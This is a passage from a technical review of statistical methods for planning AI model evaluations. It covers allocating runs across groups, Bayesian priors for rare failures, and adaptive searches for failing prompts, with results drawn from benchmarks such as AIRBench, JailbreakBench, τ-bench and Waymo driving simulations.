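This keeps every group in the plan, but 8.3% is a poor estimate for all three groups, and more than 800 times too high for A. If all three pilots show no failures, which happens 54% of the time, the groups get the same estimate. The evaluator then divides the runs only by share of use, as if there had been no pilot.

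The table shows how much the prior changes the plan when the pilot results are the same. In every row, all 30 pilot runs passed, and the totals include those runs. The evaluator uses Neyman allocation but replaces θ(1 − θ) with its posterior mean. In the right-hand column, a failure in C counts 1,000 times as much as one in A or B.

| Prior | Runs on A, B and C: ordinary failure rate | Runs on A, B and C: severity-weighted average |
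|---|---|---|
| Uniform for every group | 891, 99, 10 | 818, 91, 91 |
| A has a prior worth 10,000 runs with one failure; B and C uniform | 251, 739, 10 | 145, 427, 428 |
| C has a prior worth 1,000 runs with one failure; A and B uniform | 891, 99, 10 | 889, 99, 12 |

With the severity weights, C gets between 12 and 428 runs, depending on the evaluator. The evaluator who gives it 12 has assumed that it fails once in 1,000 runs, but it fails once in 20. Ten runs without a failure can do almost nothing to correct an assumption that carries as much weight as 1,000 runs.

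A weaker prior moves the estimate closer to the observed share, but it is hard to know how weak the prior should be. Shen and colleagues tried many symmetric Beta priors on their benchmark data. The best-fitting ones carried only about as much weight as a quarter of a run, and under such a prior the mean after ten runs without a failure is about 1%. These priors fit well because models passed or failed many of the questions nearly every time.

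Shen and colleagues get better results by estimating the prior from the whole pilot. If most questions give the same result on every run, their method infers that the true pass rate of any such question is probably close to 0% or 100%. Compared with equal repetition, the method reduced the variance by 13% with eight runs per question and by 34% with 64. It did worse for only one of the 107 combinations of model and benchmark that they could compare, where its variance was at most 2.4% higher.

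Sharing information this way is risky when failures are rare. A dangerous group that shows no failures in the pilot gets a low estimate because the groups around it are safe. That is reasonable if the evaluator cannot tell the groups apart, but an evaluator who suspects one of them should give it a separate prior.

### Drawing the variance at random

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, in *TS-Neyman*, deal with sparse pilots by keeping the uncertainty about each group's variance and choosing one run at a time. The name combines Neyman allocation with Thompson sampling, the technique of acting on random draws from the posterior that Ji and colleagues also used. The steps are:

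1. Run at least two inputs from every group.
2. For each group, draw a plausible variance σ̃² from its posterior.
3. Compute W²σ̃²/(n(n + 1)), where W is the group's share of use and n its runs so far. This is how much one more run would reduce the variance of the overall estimate if the draw were correct.
4. Run an input from the group with the largest value, update that group's posterior and return to step 2.

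The draw in step 2 comes from

$$\tilde\sigma^2=\frac{\nu_0s_0^2+(n-1)s^2}{\chi^2_{\nu_0+n-1}},$$

where s² is the observed variance, s₀² is a prior guess at the variance, ν₀ is the weight of that guess, and the denominator is a random draw from a chi-squared distribution. After a clean pilot s² is zero, but the prior guess keeps the draw above zero. A group with few runs also has widely varying draws, so from time to time one is large enough to earn it another run.

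Morikawa and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of groups, the shares of the budget converge to the ideal Neyman allocation and the variance of the estimate converges to the lowest achievable. They assume that every group has some variance and that each result arrives before the next choice.

They tested the method on three sets of data. The first had artificial pass-or-fail scores in five groups, with between 1,000 and 50,000 inputs per group and error rates from 2% in the largest group to 35% in the smallest. The second had the same group sizes but continuous scores. The third used a classifier's recorded errors on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, split into fifths by the classifier's confidence, with error rates from 2.1% to 31.2%. Budgets ranged from 100 to 2,000 runs or labels. The figures below give the squared error as a multiple of the ideal allocation's squared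 error.

| Method | Artificial pass-or-fail scores | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| *TS-Neyman* | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| Equal split | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| Plug-in rule, one allocation after the pilot | 3.8 to 38 | 1.3 to 16 |
| Plug-in rule, updated after every run | 4.7 to 79 | 1.8 to 34 |

On CivilComments the plug-in rules did worse relative to the ideal allocation as the budget grew. The updated version's squared error rose from 1.8 times the ideal allocation's at 100 labels to 34 times at 2,000. The ideal allocation's squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the budget, so the plug-in rule's error must have hardly fallen, even with 20 times as many labels. It used 1,506 of the 2,000 labels on the least confident fifth of the comments, where the ideal number was 703 and *TS-Neyman* used 695. Updating after every run doesn't improve the estimate for a group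 that the rule has stopped sampling, because no new data comes in for that group.

The problem is much milder with continuous scores, because even a few of them are rarely all equal. In a separate test with such scores, the updated plug-in rule's squared error was up to three times the ideal after a pilot of two runs per group, but within 2% of the ideal after a pilot of five.

These results are good evidence that an evaluator should not trust an observed variance of zero. They don't show whether *TS-Neyman* finds rare failures, because the lowest error rate in the pass-or-fail data was about 2%. The method is still designed to estimate the average accurately. In the example with groups A, B and C, with ν₀ = 2 and s₀² = 0.25 (one of the settings that Morikawa and colleagues tried), C is practically certain to get no more of the 1,000 runs after ten clean runs on each group. Its share of use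 is 9,000 times smaller than A's, so at the same variance and number of runs its value in step 3 is 81 million times smaller. Morikawa and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend a minimum number of runs for groups that matter for safety or fairness.

### When nearly every prompt looks safe

An evaluator may want to know how many prompts are reliable rather than an average. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each prompt its own Beta prior and count the prompts whose probability of a good result exceeds a threshold. Their adaptive method runs whichever prompt should most reduce the uncertainty about this count. Once a prompt's probability is clearly above or below the threshold, running it again reduces that uncertainty very little.

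The adaptive method reached the same accuracy as running every prompt equally often, but used less of the budget. It saved 48% on MT-Bench, where a judge compares two models' answers to 80 prompts; 47% on 15 household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld; and 40% on 27 questions from GAIA, a test of AI assistants that use tools.

The adaptive method saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when the aim was to count the requests that GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly all of them almost every time, so the method had little basis for choosing one prompt over another. With the threshold at 80% or lower, the method saved between 54% and 84%, because a few refusals are enough to put most prompts clearly above such a threshold. But a test for rare failures needs a threshold even stricter than 95%, so the result with no saving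 is more relevant.

Repeating each request was still worthwhile on JailbreakBench. With randomness turned off, the model refused 98 of the 100 requests. With randomness on and 50 answers to each request, the most likely number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94.

On the same benchmark, the estimated count of safe prompts depended strongly on the prior. Longjohn and colleagues repeated their analysis with five symmetric Beta priors, ranging from the uniform prior to one with only as much weight as a fifth of a run. With two runs per prompt, the choice of prior changed the average error in the count by about 65 prompts out of 100 under equal repetition and by about 70 under the adaptive method. With five runs per prompt, the differences were still about 60 and 70. On the other three benchmarks, the prior never changed the error by more than ten prompts.

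Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 requests twice and the model refuses every time. Under the uniform prior, the expected number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% is 14. Under the weakest of the five priors, it is 82. Depending on the prior, the evaluator could therefore use the same 200 refusals, with no failures, to report that most of the requests are safe or that most may not be.

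### Finding the prompts that fail later

A plan based only on each prompt's past results can't distinguish between prompts that have had the same number of runs and no failures, but the content of the prompts may help. Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether it does in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, using the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by categories of risk. They ran every prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate test.

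| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate in 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with 5 clean runs that failed in the longer test | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |

The longer test was a waste of money for anyone who wanted only the average failure rate on this benchmark. The five-run test already had 28,470 results for each model, and another 854,100 barely changed the estimate. But the five-run test missed about half of the prompts that can fail for Qwen and about 70% for Gemma. This is expected when failures are rare, because a prompt that fails on 2% of runs has a 90% chance of passing five times in a row and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

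Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a model to predict failures from each prompt's text and embedding, using only the five-run results. They scored each prompt with a version of the model that had not been trained on any prompt with the same intent, and ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs. For Qwen, 41% of the prompts in the top tenth of this ranking failed in the longer test, compared with 16% of all the prompts that had passed all five runs. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% that a random tenth would contain.

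Much of this is possible without training a model. Ranking Qwen's prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar known failures put 24% of the hidden failures in the top tenth. Running more prompts that resemble known failures is therefore nearly as good here as training a model, although it needs some known failures to start from. Picking the longest prompts did worse than chance for Qwen and better than chance for Gemma.

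The ranking leaves about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures outside the top tenth, so a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Running Qwen's top 493 prompts 150 times each also takes 73,950 runs, more than twice as many as the original five-run test. Those runs would find 201 prompts that can fail, compared with about 79 from a random choice of 493.

The grader is the main reason for caution. GPT-4o mini graded every answer, and one of the two authors graded 200 of the same answers without seeing its grades. They agreed on 80%. Judged by the human grades, 19% of the grader's flags were wrong, and it missed 24% of the failures. With 150 runs per prompt, even very rare false alarms matter, because a single one makes a safe prompt look like a hidden failure. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.12% of harmless answers at random, 16% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once,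 which is the share observed for Qwen.

The Gemma results suggest that random false alarms explain only some of Qwen's 790 hidden failures. Only 3.8% of Gemma's clean prompts failed later, so the grader's random false-alarm rate on Gemma's answers can't be much above 0.026%. At that rate, false alarms would account for at most about 190 of the 790. But Qwen's answers may be harder to grade, and a grader that misreads certain subjects would also produce false alarms that a model could predict from the prompt. A person could settle much of this by reading the flagged answers for a sample of the 790 prompts, since one confirmed failure shows that a prompt can fail.

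## Which utilities search for failures, and how well do they work?

Some discovery utilities reward each failure found, and others reward knowing where the failures are. The two kinds select different inputs to test next, both after a failure and after a harmless answer.

### Mapping where the score passes a threshold

Level-set estimation aims to sort every input in the pool into those that score above a threshold h and those that score below it. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, do this with a Gaussian process:

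1. For each unsorted input, compute the range μ(x) ± bσ(x), where σ is the standard deviation and b is a chosen multiplier. Keep only the part of the range that overlaps with all the earlier ranges for that input.
2. If the whole range lies above h, file the input as failing. If it all lies below h, file it as safe.
3. Among the remaining inputs, run the one whose range extends furthest past h on its shorter side.
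4. Update the surrogate and repeat until every input has been filed.

An older rule called straddle is nearly the same. It runs the input with the largest value of

$$1.96\,\sigma(x)-|\mu(x)-h|,$$

which is high when the surrogate is uncertain and its prediction is close to the threshold.

The earlier Gaussian process example had a predicted severity of 0.2 everywhere, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, an input unrelated to anything tested so far has a straddle value of 0.09. The table gives the straddle value for an input that has a correlation of 0.8 with the one just run.

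| Severity of the run | Predicted severity of the similar input | Its straddle value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (worst possible) | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | **0.25** |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.0 | 0.07 | −0.15 |

After a harmless answer, the rule selects prompts from a different region. After a moderate failure, it selects similar prompts. After the worst possible failure, it again selects prompts from a different region, because similar prompts will probably fail too and the goal is to find the edge of the failing region.

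An evaluator who cares only about inputs that fail can change the utility. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the run that is expected to enlarge most the region identified as above the threshold, so their utility gives no credit for confirming that an input is safe. *Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, shows that a variance-minimising rule can also search for failures if it counts variance only at inputs that the surrogate has not yet classified as above or below the threshold.

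Gotovos and colleagues compared their algorithm and straddle with a rule that always runs the input with the highest variance, using response times from 1,568 internet servers and chlorophyll levels in Lake Zurich. Their algorithm and straddle performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the maximum-variance rule at identifying the points above the threshold. The maximum-variance rule is a simple method related to the error-minimising designs, so this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of utility matters. These results don't show how the methods compare when failures are very rare.

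Step 2 is risky for rare failures because the algorithm never reopens a decision. The guarantee that Gotovos and colleagues prove requires a multiplier, b, that grows during the test. For a pool of 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, b is 4.6 at the first run and 6.3 at the hundredth. They considered this too cautious in practice and used 3. Suppose the surrogate initially predicts a severity of 0.01 for a prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top of its range is 0.31 with a multiplier of 3 and 0.47 with 4.6. With either multiplier, the algorithm permanently classifies the prompt as safe before running anything. The guarantee holds only if the surrogate's assumptions are right.

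### Counting the failures found

Active search uses a simpler utility. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, set it beside an error-minimising one for the same pool:

$$u_{\text{search}}=\sum_i y_i,\qquad u_{\text{survey}}=-\mathrm{Var}(\text{number of failures in the pool}\mid\text{data}),$$

where y_i is 1 if the tested input i fails and 0 if it passes. Each input has one fixed result, so nothing is gained by running it twice.

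In their experiments, an input's failure probability is (0.1 + f) / (1 + n), where n is the number of its nearest neighbours that have been tested and f is the number of those that failed. The probability is 10% with no tested neighbours, 55% if the only one tested failed, and 5% if it passed. A search that always tests the input most likely to fail therefore stays close to a failure and moves away from a pass.

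That is the best policy for the last run of the budget. Before then, it can be better to run an input that is less likely to fail but would reveal more about other inputs. Garnett and colleagues illustrate this with three inputs and two runs. Two of the inputs form a pair that either both fail or both pass, and the third is unrelated to them. If each input in the pair has a 10% chance of failing and the third has a 15% chance, starting with the input most likely to fail finds 0.25 failures on average. Starting with one of the pair finds 0.335, because if it fails, the evaluator can run the other, which is certain to fail too, and if it passes, the evaluator can run the unrelated input.

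The survey utility also runs a twin first, since the twins contribute most of the uncertainty about the total. Whatever the result, it then runs the unrelated input, because the first twin's result also reveals the second's. It finds 0.25 failures on average. Active search therefore gains its extra 0.085 failures entirely by running a prompt that the evaluator already knows will fail. If the twins share one fault, active search finds 0.235 distinct faults on average and the survey finds 0.25.

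The number of cases a search must check to look ahead grows as (2N)^ℓ for a pool of N inputs and ℓ runs, so looking three runs ahead in a pool of 1,000 means checking about 8 billion cases. Garnett and colleagues prove that a policy with a longer horizon can outperform one with a shorter horizon by any factor. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible result. Practical searches therefore use approximations.

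Active search helps much less with finding the first failure. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts in 1,000 clusters of ten, and only the prompts in one unknown cluster fail, all ten of them. The evaluator knows which prompts belong to each cluster and can run 100 prompts. Until one fails, the best search runs one prompt from each new cluster, as would a plan that minimises prediction error, so both have a 10% chance of finding the failing cluster. If the search finds it, it then runs the other prompts in that cluster. This raises the average number of failures found per evaluation to 0.96, against 0.10 for the error-minimising plan.

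An evaluator can improve those odds only with information about which clusters are more suspicious, from earlier models or from the prompts' content.

### Weighting failures by severity

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) applies a discovery utility to AI agents. Agents can fail on one attempt at a task and succeed on the next, so here it does make sense to run the same input repeatedly. Each scenario has a fixed severity score I, which is 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a record and involves a payment or a confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks something up. The utility is the total severity of the failures observed.

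The selection rule is Thompson sampling, which Ji and colleagues and *TS-Neyman* also used for estimation:

1. Give each scenario a uniform prior for its failure probability.
2. Draw a plausible failure probability for each scenario from its current posterior.
3. Multiply each draw by the scenario's severity score.
4. Run the scenario with the largest product, update its posterior and return to step 2.

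A scenario that has failed once gets a higher draw than an untested scenario of equal severity two times in three. A scenario that has passed once does so one time in three, and one that has passed ten times does so one time in twelve. The rule therefore returns to failures without abandoning a scenario after a few passes. Severity also has a large effect. In at least 80% of draws, an untested scenario with a severity score of 5 beats a lookup task that is certain to fail.

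A second version also uses results from some scenarios to estimate failure rates in others. After each run, a logistic regression predicts every scenario's failure probability from 17 features, such as whether the task involves a payment. Each prediction then counts as two extra runs in its scenario's posterior.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested these rules on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, 50 of them from the benchmark τ-bench. They had already recorded 824 trials with an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and replayed them in the order each rule would have selected them. The table shows the severity-weighted failures each rule found, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of trials.

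| Rule | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally often | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate, with 10% random choices | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| The same, multiplied by severity | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | **90.3%** | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | **86.1%** | 90.1% | 99.7% |

At 50 trials, the version with scenario features scored about 3.5 times as much as equal allocation. The published costs and failures per dollar imply that it found about 44 failures, compared with about 22 for equal allocation, so its failures were also about 1.7 times as severe on average. The severity scores were fixed beforehand, so much of the improvement came from running tasks already known to matter.

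The method's lead shrinks as the budget grows. At 700 trials it scores 1.2 times as much as equal allocation, and at 824 the lead would be zero because every rule would have used all the recorded trials. The choice among the adaptive rules also matters less than the headline result suggests. A simple rule that multiplies the observed failure rate by severity reaches 82% at 50 trials. The scenario features help in the first 100 trials, and Thompson sampling's exploration helps at 300 and 500.

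After ten clean runs on each of groups A, B and C from the earlier examples, *TS-Neyman* stops testing C, but Thompson sampling for failures continues to test it. Thompson sampling for failures ignores how common each group is, so without severity weights it gives C about a third of the next runs until something fails. If C's failures count 1,000 times as much, it gives C nearly every run and may never find a failure in B.

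### ProEval's search rule

Huang, Zeng and colleagues built a failure search into ProEval alongside the estimation method. It runs the input with the largest value of

$$\mathbf{1}\bigl[\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\ge\lambda\bigr]\times\sigma^2(x).$$

The first factor is 1 if the predicted score plus β standard deviations reaches the failure threshold λ, and 0 otherwise. The rule first discards inputs that seem unlikely to fail, then picks the remaining input with the highest variance.

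The multiplier β affects whether the rule tests similar or unrelated inputs first after a failure. In the Gaussian process example with a threshold of 0.5, an untested input has a prediction of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If β is 2, this input qualifies. After a run with a severity of 0.7, a similar input also qualifies, but its variance has halved, so the rule selects an unrelated input first. After a harmless run with a severity of 0.2, the similar input no longer qualifies. If β is 0, no input qualifies at the start, and after the failure the rule selects similar inputs first.

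The rule has difficulty reaching rare failures. To qualify, an input needs

$$\beta\ge\frac{\lambda-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}.$$

For a predicted failure score of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, β must be at least 4.9. A larger standard deviation would be unrealistic, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.01 can't have a standard deviation above 0.1. With a mean of 0.001, the limit is about 0.03 and β would have to be nearly 16.

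Setting β to 4.9 would admit such inputs, but also any input with a prediction of 0.2 and a standard deviation above 0.06. Nearly every untested input would then qualify, and the search would become the maximum-variance rule that did badly in the level-set experiments. Lowering λ has a similar effect.

Huang and colleagues tested the search on Gemini 2.5 Flash in ten runs of 100 tests each. They took the inputs from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the results with untuned text embeddings.

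| Benchmark and method | Share of tests that failed | Average tests up to the first failure | Evenness across topics | Difference between texts | Overall variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, search | **48.0%** | 3.0 | 71.9% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| StrategyQA, random choice | 17.3% | 9.3 | 68.4% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K, search | **30.0%** | 4.0 | 75.8% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K, random choice | 7.0% | 11.7 | 67.1% | 1.00 | 0.59 |

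The search found about three times as many failures on StrategyQA and four times as many on GSM8K. The embeddings worked less well for estimation, where choosing inputs by the variance rule did worse than choosing them at random. A search only needs to rank likely failures above unlikely ones, so it can work with predictions that are too inaccurate for estimating an average.

The failures the search found were spread slightly more evenly across topics than the random ones, but their texts were more alike. The overall variety score is half the topic measure plus a quarter of the text measure, and neither measure can exceed 1, so the highest possible score is 0.75. Huang and colleagues nevertheless interpret a score of 0.9 or more as highly distinct failures. They interpret a score of about 0.5 as minor variations of the same failure pattern, which is also hard to accept, because random choice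 scored only 0.59 and random benchmark questions are unlikely to be variations on a single fault. The drop in the text measure from 1.00 to about 0.7 is better evidence that the search returns similar failures.

Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro write new questions modelled on the inputs that the rule ranked highest. One version also told Gemini to move the question to a different topic, which the method chose by balancing past failures against exploration. On StrategyQA-style questions, this raised overall variety from 0.71 to 0.74 but reduced the share of questions that produced failures from 40.3% to 26.0%, below the 30.3% for questions written without any guidance. On mathematics, the version with topics produced failures on 31.3% of questions, compared with 7.3% for unguided questions.

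Rewarding failures can also reward bad questions. One published mathematics failure is a question about how much of a rug lies outside four identical square panels, but the question never gives the size of the panels. Human reviewers checked 80 generated questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. Most of its errors hid failures, because Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake and was marked correct. But a search will keep returning to any kind of question where the reference answer is wrong or the wording is unclear, so an evaluator should check a sample of the failures before counting them.

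### Many copies of one fault

The airline study has a similar problem with repetition. Every failure of a scenario receives the full severity score, even if the agent makes the same mistake each time. The scenarios had about 12 recorded trials on average, so four or five of them could have supplied all 50 trials. None of the study's metrics counts distinct faults or distinct scenarios that failed. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones. The repetition could be worse in a live test, because the replay forced each rule to move on to another scenario when a scenario's recorded trials ran out.

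A second failure does have some value. It shows that the first was not a fluke, and several examples can help a developer find the cause. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, a separate project from ProEval, propose a utility that reflects this:

$$U=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min(n_k,m),$$

where K is the number of failure modes found, n_k is the number of failures in mode k, and m is the most that the evaluator will count for any one mode. A failure mode is a recurring pattern of errors with a common cause. If m is 3, then 20 failures of one kind are worth 3, while ten failures of ten different kinds are worth 10.

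To illustrate the effect, suppose groups A, B and C make up 90%, 9.99% and 0.01% of use, and the model fails on 0.01%, 1% and 5% of runs in them, respectively. The evaluator knows these probabilities, has 1,000 runs and treats each group's failures as one mode.

| Aim | Runs on A, B and C | Expected failures | Chance of seeing B fail | Chance of seeing C fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate overall failure rate (Neyman) | 475, 524, 1 | 5.3 | 99% | 5% |
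| As many failures as possible | 0, 0, 1,000 | **50** | 0% | almost 100% |
| As many as possible, counting at most three per group | 0, about 800, about 200 | 18 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A search that counts every failure equally finds the most failures but misses B, which accounts for 91% of failures in use. The cap reduces the number found by nearly two-thirds, but the evaluator almost certainly learns that both B and C can fail. Neither search tests A, which has the rarest failures.

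In practice nobody knows the failure modes beforehand. *PROBELLM* uses a tree search rather than optimising the capped utility directly. The search alternates between questions on new topics and small variations on earlier ones. *PROBELLM* then describes each error in words and groups similar failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the existing benchmarks gave 4 groups containing about 241 failures, while *PROBELLM* gave 19 groups containing about 239. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of groups rose from 2 to 11, with fewer failures in total. These figures suggest that the method finds more varied failures, although the number of groups depends on how a language model describes the errors and on the clustering method.

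Counting recurring patterns can leave out a serious failure that appears only once. Across five models, between 32% and 51% of the failures that *PROBELLM* found were isolated, and the clustering treated them as noise. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour should read these failures individually, since one of them may be the only example of its kind.

### What the tests say about rare failures

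Huang and colleagues present ProEval to lay readers as a way to avoid missing rare but dangerous mistakes. But the failures in their search experiments were wrong answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, and these were neither rare nor dangerous. The airline study included harmful actions, but its failures were even more common.

| Test | Failures with random or equal testing | Failures with the search |
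|---|---|---|
| ProEval, StrategyQA | 17.3% | 48.0% |
| ProEval, GSM8K | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Airline scenarios, 50 trials | about 43% | about 87% |

*PROBELLM* does not test rare failures either. Between 31% and 90% of the questions it generated produced an error, depending on the model and the starting benchmark.

The same improvement may not carry over to rare failures, because these searches improve by learning from failures. If a search could multiply a failure rate of 0.1% by 4.3, as ProEval did on GSM8K, 100 tests would have a 35% chance of finding a failure, compared with about 10% for random choice. But on GSM8K the first failure came after an average of four tests, whereas at a failure rate of 0.1%, 50 random trials have a 95% chance of containing no failures. A Thompson sampler that has seen only passes can only spread its runs over the scenarios with the highest severity scores. That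 may still be a sensible plan, but any benefit would come from the severity scores. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials and no failures is unexamined, not verified safe.

None of these studies directly compares an error-minimising utility with a discovery utility on rare harmful behaviour. The level-set experiments come closest, but they used a lake and a computer network. Uesato and colleagues studied rare failures, but they compared each result with random testing, so they don't show how many failures an error-minimising plan would have found with the same budget.

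Replaying recorded runs could provide the missing comparison without new model runs. Broadwater and Broadwater's longer test of Gemma would suit this, because only 0.63% of its runs failed. Researchers could give an error-minimising rule and a discovery rule the same surrogate and small budget, then count how many distinct failing prompts each finds. They would first need to check the recorded failures by hand, because when failures are this rare, a search could easily learn to find the grader's mistakes instead of real failures.

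## Can one plan both estimate the failure rate and find failures?

A failure rate with a stated uncertainty can help a company decide whether to release a model. Kim and colleagues cite GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model that broke no rule on 99.9441% of OpenAI's internal safety tests. If those tests resembled ordinary use, the other 0.0559% would mean about 560 failures per million requests. With a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the 95% range would be about 360 to 760, and a company with a limit of 1,000 per million could conclude that the model is below it. A list of 500 failures doesn't allow that comparison, because a long enough search could find 500 failures whether a model fails once in a hundred requests or once in ten million.

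A single failure is useful because somebody can read it and fix the cause. On one of Kim and colleagues' mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept converting a cup of water into 16 teaspoons, though the problem didn't call for it. A developer can see that mistake from one transcript and write training examples to correct it.

A precise average can hide such a failure. In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, eliminating all of C's failures would lower the overall failure rate only from 0.1094% to 0.1089%, even if they were the only failures that could kill someone.

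Estimating the failure rate and finding failures also call for different ways of dividing a limited number of trials. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that an accurate average can require many items with few trials each, while a search for severe failures benefits from concentrating trials on fewer items.

### Correcting the share of failures in a search

Suppose an evaluator searches for failures and counts at most three per group. As in the earlier example, the evaluator makes about 800 runs on B and 200 on C, and finds about 8 failures in B and 10 in C. These failures are 1.8% of the runs, more than 16 times the true failure rate of 0.109%.

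The weights from importance sampling, here each group's share of use divided by its share of the runs, correct this:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(8\times\frac{0.0999}{0.8}+10\times\frac{0.0001}{0.2}\right)=0.1004\%.$$

After weighting, the 18 failures count as about one failure. The estimate is still slightly low because the search never ran A, and no weight can correct for a group with no runs. The same problem affects any rule that always runs the highest-scoring input, since every other input then has no chance of being selected.

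Drawing some of the runs from expected use gives every input a chance of being selected. The table shows 1,000 runs split between these draws and the search.

| Share of runs drawn from expected use | Runs on A, B and C | Standard error of the failure rate, in percentage points | Expected failures | Chance of seeing C fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 800, 200 | A is missing from the estimate | 18 | almost 100% |
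| 10% | 90, 730, 180 | 0.102 | 16 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 450, 450, 100 | **0.063** | 9.5 | 99% |
| All | 900, 100, 0.1 (on average) | 0.105 | 1.1 | 0.5% |

The half-and-half plan does well on both aims. Its standard error is close to the 0.060 of Neyman allocation, and it is almost certain to show that C can fail. The standard error is low partly because the search makes many runs on B, which also help estimate the failure rate. If the search made all 500 of its runs on C, the standard error would be 0.147, about the same as for 500 random runs.

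With only 10% of the runs drawn from expected use, the estimate is unbiased but sensitive to a single failure in A. That failure has a weight of 10, so it adds one percentage point to the estimate, but A's true contribution is only 0.009 points. In about 99% of evaluations, no run in A fails and the estimate tends to be a little low, while in the rest it is about ten times too high.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern on coding tasks where a model can fail in several ways. The method samples under conditions that make failures more common, and one version then reweights the results. When the sample contained few of the kinds of failure that the model really produces, the reweighted estimates were far below the true count. Sometimes they were far above it, because a single occurrence of a rare failure dominated the estimate.

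### Waymo's plan for driving simulations

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), working at the self-driving car company Waymo, set out to both estimate the failure rate and find failures in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*. Their pool was 44,911 recorded segments of driving. A simulator replays each segment 32 times and measures how close the car comes to a collision, in units of time. The segment's score is the 25th percentile of those 32 measurements. A segment counts as a failure if its score is below a threshold, which Sinha and colleagues set so that 1% of segments failed.

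A Gaussian process predicts the score of every segment, which gives each one a probability p(x) of failing. The selection rule picks the run that should most reduce the average of

$$p(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)$$

over the pool. Sinha and colleagues prove that this average is an upper limit on the variance of the estimated failure rate. So the utility minimises error, but unlike the variance rule for predicting every score, it depends on the results.

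In the earlier severity example, the surrogate predicts a severity of 0.2 for every prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a severity of at least 0.5 counts as a failure. For an untested prompt, p(1 − p) is therefore 0.06. Suppose the evaluator runs another prompt whose severity has a correlation of 0.8 with the untested prompt's. A score of 0.2 on that run lowers the untested prompt's p(1 − p) to 0.016, and a score of 0.7 raises it to 0.25. A near miss of 0.45 raises it to 0.13, so the rule can move towards a failing region before any run has failed. Pass-or-fail scores would not distinguish the near miss from any other pass.

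The method also uses smaller simulations, which replay a segment five times and take 5/32 of the compute of a full simulation. The surrogate learns how far the scores from these smaller simulations differ from the full ones, and the rule divides each run's expected benefit by the compute it takes. After three small batches, which together take as much compute as 50 full simulations, the evaluator stops updating the surrogate. The evaluator then draws about 2,250 segments, with probabilities that rise steeply with p(x), and uses those probabilities to correct the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling.

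| How the evaluator chose segments | Share of all failing segments found | Relative variance of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores, no surrogate | 4.8% | 0.135 |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 0.044 |
| Surrogate trained on random segments | 36.8% | 0.057 |
| Surrogate trained on segments picked by the rule | 38.8% | 0.0097 |
| Random segments, with cheap simulations | 46.0% | 0.0143 |
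| Segments picked by the rule, with cheap simulations | **51.1%** | **0.0085** |

Relative variance is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true rate, so 0.0085 means a typical error of about 9%. The full method found roughly 230 of the 449 failing segments, while random testing would find about 22. The cross-entropy method did poorly because it kept sampling only some of the failing regions.

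Using a surrogate at all accounted for most of the extra failures found. Choosing its training segments by the rule raised the share of failures found by only two to five percentage points, but it reduced the variance almost sixfold when the low-compute simulations were not used.

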